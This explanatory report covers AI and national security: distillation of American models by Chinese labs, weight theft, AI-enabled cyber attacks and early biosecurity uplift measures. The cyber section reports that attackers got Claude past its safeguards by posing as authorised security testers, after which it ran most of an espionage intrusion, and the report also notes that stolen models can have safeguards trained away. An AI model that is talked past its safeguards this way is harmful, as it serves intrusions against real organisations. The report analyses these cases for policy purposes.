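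Anthropic states that it attributed the first three campaigns with "high confidence", using internet addresses, payment and request records, and in some cases reports from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. This evidence is fairly specific and shouldn't be dismissed just because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's view of the effect deserves more suspicion, because the company competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distilled capabilities and so does not show that the controls have failed, but the number of exchanges can't establish how much of that progress depends on distillation.

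### The Chinese reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that have distilled Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning instead credited China's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", as Chan Ho-him reports for the Associated Press in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier interpreted the White House memorandum as an attempt to keep AI access and competition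 aligned with American interests.

The charge of double standards has some merit. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, and Sequoia considers that use legal, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. SCSP treats authorisation as the key distinction, and the commerce ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts. But a rule based on authorisation favours American developers, who may freely learn from Kimi while their Chinese competitors have no authorised way to learn from Claude.

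American companies disagree about how to respond to distillation. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed. They urged policymakers to use targeted measures against unlawful extraction and leave ordinary distillation alone. Nvidia also has an interest, since it sells chips to many companies that build on open models. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that the accusers had lobbied rather than sued because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

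### Why the number of tokens settles so little

SCSP's total says nothing about the length of an exchange. If each one produced 2,000 tokens, the campaigns yielded

$$44.8 \text{ million} \times 2{,}000 \approx 90 \text{ billion tokens}$$

A large model's pre-training set might contain 15 trillion tokens, and 90 billion is 0.6% of that. On this comparison, distillation looks trivial.

The calculation's token count per exchange and its comparison with pre-training data are both open to question. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating the volume that Moonshot and MiniMax had extracted, because much of the activity involved long coding tasks. Pre-training data is the wrong comparison if developers use distilled text mainly for fine-tuning, which uses far less data. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model, and CNAS cites an estimate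 of 6.4 billion for R1.

| Extracted text compared with | At 2,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000 to 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-trillion-token pre-training set | 0.6% | 3% to 7.5% |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 4.5 times as large | 22 to 56 times |
| R1's fine-tuning set | 14 times as large | 70 to 175 times |

The same campaigns could therefore have yielded a negligible amount of data or more than anyone needs. The DeepSeek figures show how much the judgment depends on the number of tokens per exchange. Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter to its next model. At 25,000 tokens each, however, they would total 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion or so that Epoch AI estimates is needed to distil R1 into a smaller model. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total only 0.3 billion.

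Much of the extracted text never becomes training data. Developers often use a strong model to sort, correct or grade material they already have, so a large amount of output may produce only a little improved text. Some of the output may even make a model trained on it worse. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen this happen with a particular teacher model's answers, and that the best teacher is frequently a smaller model that nobody expected.

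What a developer does with the text matters as well. In experiments on school-level and competition mathematics, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared students that treated every answer alike with students that gave more weight to the useful ones. They derive a rule in which an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{\eta\, v(x,y)}$$

where $v$ measures how much training on that answer helps the student and $\eta$ sets how selective the student is. The teachers in these tests had defences meant to make their answers less useful for training. Selective students nevertheless scored roughly 50% higher than indiscriminate ones trained on the same text. The number of tokens had not changed at all.

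The value of copied output also depends on its subject. Anthropic found that the February campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. These were Claude's strongest areas. A few billion tokens of Claude's output in these areas could be worth more to Moonshot than a trillion tokens of ordinary web text, which it can collect for itself.

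### How many months copying might save

CNAS makes the fullest case that distillation saves Chinese developers a lot of time. It argues that these are capable firms in a highly competitive market, and that their investment in distillation "would be a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. It quotes Fudan University researcher Wang Xiang, who has urged Chinese companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has a less developed industry for selling expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data from American models instead.

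Investment in distillation implies only that it is worth more than it costs, and the cost may be low, since the agencies themselves describe companies buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. As thezvi observes, Moonshot would clearly do it "even if it helped only a little". The lack of a data industry is also weak evidence of how Chinese labs would do without American models. Beren notes that American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could write them. If Chinese labs prefer to use models because they are cheaper and less trouble, cutting off access would raise the labs' costs and delay them for a while, but would not hamper them massively.

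The timing of China's progress gives the doubters some support. On Epoch AI's index, which SCSP reproduces, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up happened before the period they describe, and the gap widened during the first year of that period. This pattern would be unexpected if distillation were the main thing keeping China close. It isn't decisive, though, because earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown faster without the campaigns.

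Followers also catch up without taking anything from the leader. Once a leader shows that something is possible, its rivals know where to put their effort. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months.

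Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute allows a rough upper limit. Suppose that distillation cuts a developer's compute needs to a third, and that it has no other way to make up the difference. It would then have to wait for its compute to triple. If its compute doubled every nine months, as the worldwide total does, that would take

$$9 \times \log_2 3 \approx 14 \text{ months}$$

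The true saving is almost certainly lower, because a developer has other options and because the threefold figure fits easily distilled abilities better than those that need long reinforcement learning. A saving of a few months seems more plausible than zero or 14 months, though nobody has measured it. As CNAS explains, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

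The effect could last longer than a single model for two reasons. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability, the others can freely distil it from that developer's model. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, adds that a better model is also a better tool for building the next one. Lambert nevertheless expects distillation from closed American models to keep losing importance, because reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability than it used to and the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

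The benefits can reach the Chinese armed forces. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and reports that military and public security bodies use models built partly by distilling Western ones. According to CNAS, the unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. But a military that can download DeepSeek or Qwen doesn't need a fraudulent Claude account, so the American contribution reaches it indirectly, through models that also contain a good deal of Chinese engineering.

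A leader can't expect to recover all the lost time by blocking access. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences on three sets of problems. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student scored between 93% and 103% of what it achieved with no defence. The exception was hiding the teacher's reasoning, which cut the student's result on a mathematics test to 46%. These tests used two related Qwen models and an unsophisticated copier. American companies already hide much of their models' reasoning and often show a summary instead, but Allouah and colleagues found that students still learned something from summaries.

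Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects distillation to become less useful as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right and the effect is large, Chinese models should fall further behind after American companies tighten access. The American lead grew on one index in autumn 2026, but this is weak evidence, because Chinese labs were also short of chips and between major releases. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February, and the Alibaba campaign, the largest it has reported, began two months later.

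### Theft of the weights

Stealing weights is much harder than distilling a model and gives the thief far more. In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels for companies that hold model weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that the company's defences would probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
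| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the *Financial Times*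 that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what stopping China would require.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the exact rating, but Anthropic itself accepts that a determined state could probably get in. In a risk report in August, it described sophisticated insiders and states that use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current protections, and added that no frontier developer could keep them out.

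CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. A state could put far more resources into such an attack. But access to a company's network does not necessarily include access to its model weights, which are very large files that the company can isolate and watch more closely than its ordinary systems.

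The RAND ratings measure how well a company could resist a theft and are not evidence that one has happened. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of theft separately from the damage. A skilled intelligence service would try to leave no sign of a theft, so the assessor should not treat the lack of a public case as reassurance. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could itself place a heavy burden on the companies. If it slows their research, the leader gives up some of its lead to protect the rest.

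### Insiders and counter-intelligence

An employee with legitimate access can avoid many defences against hackers. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that people using false identities have applied for jobs and that it expects more to do so. It adds that rivals or state-backed groups could put pressure on staff after they join.

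The companies have responded by hiring from the intelligence services and restricting access to their buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that OpenAI was recruiting from the CIA and that Anthropic was hiring former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its superintelligence laboratory.

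These measures show that the companies take espionage seriously, but not that their defences work. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that government agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. Heavy vetting can also backfire, because American labs employ many researchers born in China. If suspicion drives some of them to work for Chinese companies, the leader loses know-how without any theft.

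### What a thief gains and still lacks

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that distillation copies badly. The thief can run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards by further training. The stolen model may be one the developer has never released, which outsiders cannot distil at all. With the weights, the thief can also compute the full probabilities that purchased answers leave out, and so use the original, more effective form of distillation, which trains on those probabilities.

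The stolen model then starts to age. Suppose that a follower normally lags by $L$ months and steals the leader's best model on the day it is finished. After $t$ months, its lag is

$$\text{lag}(t) = \min(t, L)$$

If a follower that is normally seven months behind steals the leader's latest model, it is level with the leader on the first day and three months behind after three months. After seven months, its own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the theft no longer gives it an advantage. Over that period, the theft reduces its lag by an average of three and a half months, or by less than two if it needs two months to get the model working.

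A spy who remains in place does much more damage than one who steals a single model. A follower that receives every new model and gets it working within two months stays at most two months behind while the access lasts. Finding an intruder quickly may therefore protect more of the lead than making the first theft slightly harder.

The sum assumes that the stolen model does not help the follower's own research. If the model is good at AI research, the follower's normal lag will also shrink, and part of the gain will remain after the model is obsolete. The size of that part depends on the follower's other resources.

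A country that steals a frontier model still needs many chips to run it for many users or agents, and may have to adapt it to a different kind of chip. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, so it could run far fewer copies. This would seriously hamper efforts to run an economy on AI or automate research, but it would matter much less to an intelligence service using a few hundred copies.

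Stolen weights don't come with the training data, the record of failed experiments or the people who know why the developer made each choice. A thief can use and modify the model but may still be unable to build its successor. Trade secrets like those the Google engineer allegedly took may therefore be worth more over several years than any single set of weights.

After a theft, the leader goes on to train its next model, with more compute and with the staff who built the last one. The thief will fall behind again unless it still has access.

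A thief may also want an AI's discoveries rather than the model itself. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data. Faisal points out that a rival could steal these discoveries. A written description of a code-breaking method would fit in an email, and a state could use it without running the AI that found it.

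## Weighing AI-enabled cyber attacks against AI-enabled defence

A leading state can lose some of its advantage to cyber attacks even while it keeps its lead in AI models. An attacker needs only a model good enough to get into a ministry, a laboratory or a power company, and some cheap models now are. So far AI has mostly made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, but in 2026 they found far more than they repaired.

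### What AI changes about an attack

Breaking into a network by hand takes a skilled person's time at every step. In 2026 many attackers turned to agentic frameworks, software that needs only a goal from its operator and uses an AI model to plan the intrusion, carry out each stage and adjust the plan to fit what it finds. One operator can attack many organisations at once. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far.

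Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failure. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though that may change if someone builds a stealthier framework.

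The NCSC adds that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, seems to disagree. DiMolfetta's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers* quotes him as saying that many criminal groups now have "nation-state-type capabilities". Both can be right if AI mainly adds labour. A gang that could never have employed fifty skilled operators can now run software that does much of their work using familiar techniques.

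According to the FBI's cyber strategy, state-sponsored hackers seek intelligence, proprietary data, and access to infrastructure that they could disrupt later. The proprietary data they steal can include AI models and research. PC Gamer's *'This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat'* describes an advisory in which several American agencies warn that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and machinery. There is less public evidence about military networks, since armed forces seldom disclose intrusions. But an attacker can also hamper a military by attacking the civilian power, telephone and cloud services it depends on.

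### The main cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented campaign. In September 2025 the company found that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

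Anthropic could see the attackers' requests, so its estimate of how much of the work was automated is better evidence than an outsider could produce. The 10% to 20% that wasn't automated may still have included the most important decisions, such as whom to attack. Outsiders are less able to check the company's conclusion that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a later attack on Taiwan's government in which the intruders again claimed to be authorised testers. Dream, an Israeli security firm, called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. In October, Microsoft and CrowdStrike each reported a Chinese group using ARTEX, an open-source framework intended for security testing.

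| Case | Targets and results | Role of AI | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | About 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies; some intrusions succeeded | 80% to 90% of the operation | Chinese state-sponsored group (Anthropic) |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | 21 government systems mapped, at least 85 accounts compromised, over 2,500 personnel records taken | Up to eight agents over four days | Dream could not identify the model; Taiwan's digital ministry named no source |
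| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 cloud environments; in several attacks, privileged access in under three hours | Agents attempted the sign-ins, using ARTEX | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state (Microsoft) |
| Foreign ministries and others, October 2026 | More than 200 organisations targeted; malware planted at nine | ARTEX | Vapor Panda, based in China (CrowdStrike) |

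The official warnings are broader but less detailed. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It identified no attackers and announced no arrests, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). CISA, the American cyber security agency, called the incidents it had dealt with "numerous" and did not separate attempts from break-ins. The warnings are good evidence that such attacks are widespread, but they don't show how much harm the attacks have done. Attacks may also appear to have risen more than they have because the frameworks are noisy, and defenders notice a larger share of noisy attacks.

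Taking the tools down has achieved little. ARTEX appeared in July, attackers adopted it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. A count up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of the consoles belong to legitimate testers.

### The American outages of November 2026

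Nobody has shown that an attacker caused the outages that hit the United States in mid-November. Within six days, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the NSA's classified internal network went down. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress on 18 November that this was not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The Agriculture Department reported a cyber security incident in its own systems, but that is not evidence that an attacker caused the other failures.

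Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports a separate explanation for each outage. Microsoft blamed a defect in a July server fix, a surge in traffic and the loss of nearly 14% of its capacity for an unrelated reason. The FAA traced its outage to two sites that flooded its network with data, one of which was getting a new router. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance.

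The popular theory that AI indirectly caused the outages, by finding so many flaws that companies rushed out repairs, fits the known causes only loosely. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. But Microsoft's faulty fix was four months old. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the FAA work involved replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which is not a security patch.

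Each institution investigated itself, and no federal agency has published an account covering all the failures. The board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. The institutions' explanations are detailed and differ from one another, which makes a hidden common attacker unlikely. In a crisis with a rival, however, a government might have to decide whether to retaliate before it had even that much information.

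### Why more effort may favour attackers first and defenders later

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the offence-defence balance tends to shift towards attackers at low levels of investment and towards defenders at high levels. In a land war between two small armies, the defender leaves gaps along the border that the attacker can get through. If both armies grow enough, the defender can cover the whole border. Similarly, software has a limited number of flaws, so with enough searching defenders should be able to fix nearly all of them.

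A simple sum shows the logic. Suppose that a program has $N$ flaws, that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$, and that defenders repair a share $r$ of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number of flaws left for attackers to use is

$$U = N\,p\,(1 - r\,p)$$

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 4% |
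|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better searching by both sides helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. More generally, the turning point comes when each side finds a share $p = 1/(2r)$ of the flaws, where $r$ is the share of the flaws they find that defenders repair. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, $p$ would have to be 100% or higher, so better searching by both sides always helps attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run therefore depends on repair keeping up with discovery.

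The figures for 2026 suggest that defence has not kept up. The French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. The percentage is also a poor measure for many purposes, because attackers can use one old flaw against thousands of organisations. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI agents were exploiting in November.

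Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software gives a rough idea of $r$. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review by the security firm VulnCheck that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. At the end of November, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a figure of 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087, or 12%. Both rates are far below one half, and the difference between them may partly reflect different ways of counting.

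The true position is probably better than it looks from the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site, notes that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Many of the reports are also recent, and maintainers need time to deal with them. Some may not describe real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. However, outside reviewers confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they examined, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

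The balance between attack and defence probably differs between kinds of software. Microsoft has large paid teams, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). For products like these, using AI more to search for flaws may already favour the defence. It is more likely to favour attackers where a few volunteers maintain the code or where nobody installs the fixes. A state assessing its exposure needs to know which kind of software its water companies and ministries use.

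### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by holding back its strongest model. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, selected companies and open-source projects received Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project with another access programme in October and created three tiers.

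The head start lasts only until attackers obtain an equally good model. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber security, so a head start that began in April would have ended by October or November, around the time VulnCheck counted 217 repairs. Each time a company restricts a new frontier model, defenders gain another few months, but they start with a backlog from the previous round.

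Cheap models may shorten the head start further. Tests by the security company XBOW found that mid-priced and open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2, can now complete moderately complex hacking tasks that had defeated them six months earlier. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, quotes XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, who says that users can afford to run such models for longer and so overtake a better one. The arithmetic is easy to check. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

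$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose that a frontier model costs $10 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while an open-weight model costs $1 and succeeds one time in ten. Ten attempts with the open-weight model also cost $10, and they have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. This comparison assumes that the attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences. That is often true in a test, but on a defended network nine failed attempts may alert the victim.

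Cheap open-weight models also help defenders outside Glasswing. A ministry in a country without a Glasswing partner can run one on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and doesn't need an American company's permission. The ministry still needs people to fix what the model finds.

### Punishment, attribution and denial

AI weakens the threat of punishment by removing some of the clues victims use to identify an attacker. A sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of a state's involvement if criminal gangs can carry one out too, and the FBI has found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using ARTEX. When agents run on rented servers or behind someone else's network, the address investigators find may belong to a person who knew nothing about the attack.

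The choice of model also affects whether its developer can monitor an attack. GTG-1002 had to send its requests to Anthropic, which could study them, ban the accounts and publish what it found. An attacker running an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this scrutiny. Lee adds that Chinese developers do not report crimes involving their models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

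Attribution was often slow before attackers had AI. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY, which had operated since 2018. A Chinese company ran the group, and its clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The seizure came nearly two years after QTFY's intrusions at Department of Energy laboratories, and it was a mild penalty because a state can buy new domains.

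Attribution is still possible. Microsoft and CrowdStrike linked ARTEX campaigns to particular Chinese groups within about three months of the tool's release, perhaps because the agents left so many traces. Firms can publish such findings before a government can gather the proof it wants in order to retaliate.

A rough model of the attacker's decision helps to compare punishment with denial. An attack pays if

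$$sG - c - qP > 0$$

where $s$ is the chance of success, $G$ is the value of success, $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $q$ is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and $P$ is the cost of that punishment. Suppose that success is worth 100, that one attempt in 20 succeeds and that each attempt costs 1. Without any punishment the attacker expects to gain 4 per attempt. A severe punishment worth 100 would deter it if the chance of being punished were above 4%. For espionage, which most states practise themselves, a penalty worth 10 may be more realistic, and the chance would then have to exceed 40%.

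The defender would have to cut the success rate below 1% to deter the same attacker by denial alone. If AI reduced the cost of an attempt from 1 to 0.1, the rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Lower attack costs therefore weaken deterrence by denial as well. In the Vapor Panda campaign, the attackers planted malware at fewer than 5% of their targets, but they had over 200 targets, so they still succeeded at nine.

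Denial protects a defender even from attackers it fails to discourage, and it works without knowing who they are. It's the better choice against espionage and frequent small attacks, where victims are slow to identify the culprit and unlikely to punish it severely. Defenders can also reduce what an attacker gains after getting in. The American advisory on Siemens controllers recommends isolating them from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware*. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* proposes a physical operations centre where officials could coordinate if digital communications failed.

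The threat of punishment is more credible against a large destructive attack because the victim would investigate much harder, allies would be more willing to help, and the timing might point to an obvious suspect. A state that wants to coerce another also has to make its demands known, which gives up much of its anonymity.

### Can cyber operations now rival physical force?

AI could give cyber operations a reach that few states can match with missiles. An attacker can target hundreds of organisations at once, from abroad and at little cost. The November ground stop suggests how much disruption a successful attack on one network might cause. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights after it, though the FAA doesn't attribute all of them to the stop. In July 2026 an attack on the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota showed signs of Iranian involvement.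 The Siemens advisory warns that AI-generated scripts greatly reduce the expertise and time needed for such attacks. Several such failures at once, early in a war, could delay troop movements and put a government under heavy pressure.

This evidence is suggestive but doesn't yet show that AI operations rival physical force. TechRadar doesn't report that AI played any part in the Minnesota attack, and the Siemens warning was about reconnaissance and preparation. The four campaigns in the table were intrusions, and none is known to have caused physical damage. Air travel resumed after the ground stop, while a bombed control centre takes far longer to replace. Taiwan recorded 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against its government networks in 2025, which Lee describes as industrial-scale espionage.

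Another reason for calm is that, according to the NCSC, "nearly everything" it has seen is preventable by ordinary good practice, such as closing forgotten access points and installing security fixes promptly. The agency's view deserves weight because it helps organisations respond to incidents. But organisations have had this advice for many years and often ignore it, and AI makes ignoring it more dangerous. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warns that attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

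The reassurance also applies only to the tools attackers had in November. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute has built to test hacking skills, even though its designers had planted no flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours.

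If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, attackers could have comparable models by mid-2027. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Operators of that infrastructure will find it hard to repair old equipment within hours. The FAA's router work showed that even a planned improvement can overwhelm an older system.

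## Assessing biological weapons and mass persuasion by weaker actors

A strong state loses relative advantage when small groups or weak states can cause harm that once needed a large programme, even if its own forces are as good as before. Biological weapons are the main worry. AI has made novices much better at computer-based biology tasks. The largest public laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, but it used models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date. AI is also very persuasive in experiments, but has shown little sign so far of changing public opinion on a large scale.

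### Attackers who do not fear retaliation

A cheap biological weapon would greatly increase the harm a small group could do, while adding little to what a nuclear power can already do to its enemies. The nuclear power would then have to protect its whole population against groups it may not know exist.

Threatening those people with punishment would do little to deter them. As with cyber attacks, the threat reduces an attacker's expected gain by $qP$, where $q$ is the chance of being caught and punished and $P$ is the harm the punishment does to the attacker. If a well-hidden attacker has a 2% chance of being caught and punished, a punishment with $P = 100$ reduces the expected gain by only 2. For someone who expects to die in the attack, $P$ may be close to zero, in which case even certain identification would have almost no deterrent effect. Generous and colleagues add that attackers could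 use AI to spread false accounts of who was responsible, which would lower $q$ further.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that distinguishes lone attackers from states. Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials. They mostly can't do that to a state programme, so they have to deter it. A weak state has territory and leaders to threaten, but the threat works only if the victim can show that the state, rather than a group it secretly supplied, was responsible.

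The benefit from AI also varies with the attacker. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to make use of it. Insiders can bypass many checks. States gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but a modest improvement may matter more for a team that already has specialists and laboratories. Most uplift studies test novices, so they provide little evidence about such teams.

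### Measuring uplift on a computer

Knowledge tests are the cheapest measure. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about specialised laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. A high score is evidence that a model has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask or be able to follow the answer in a laboratory.

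Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The scoring is based on what the laboratory decided, so it may penalise some sensible alternatives.

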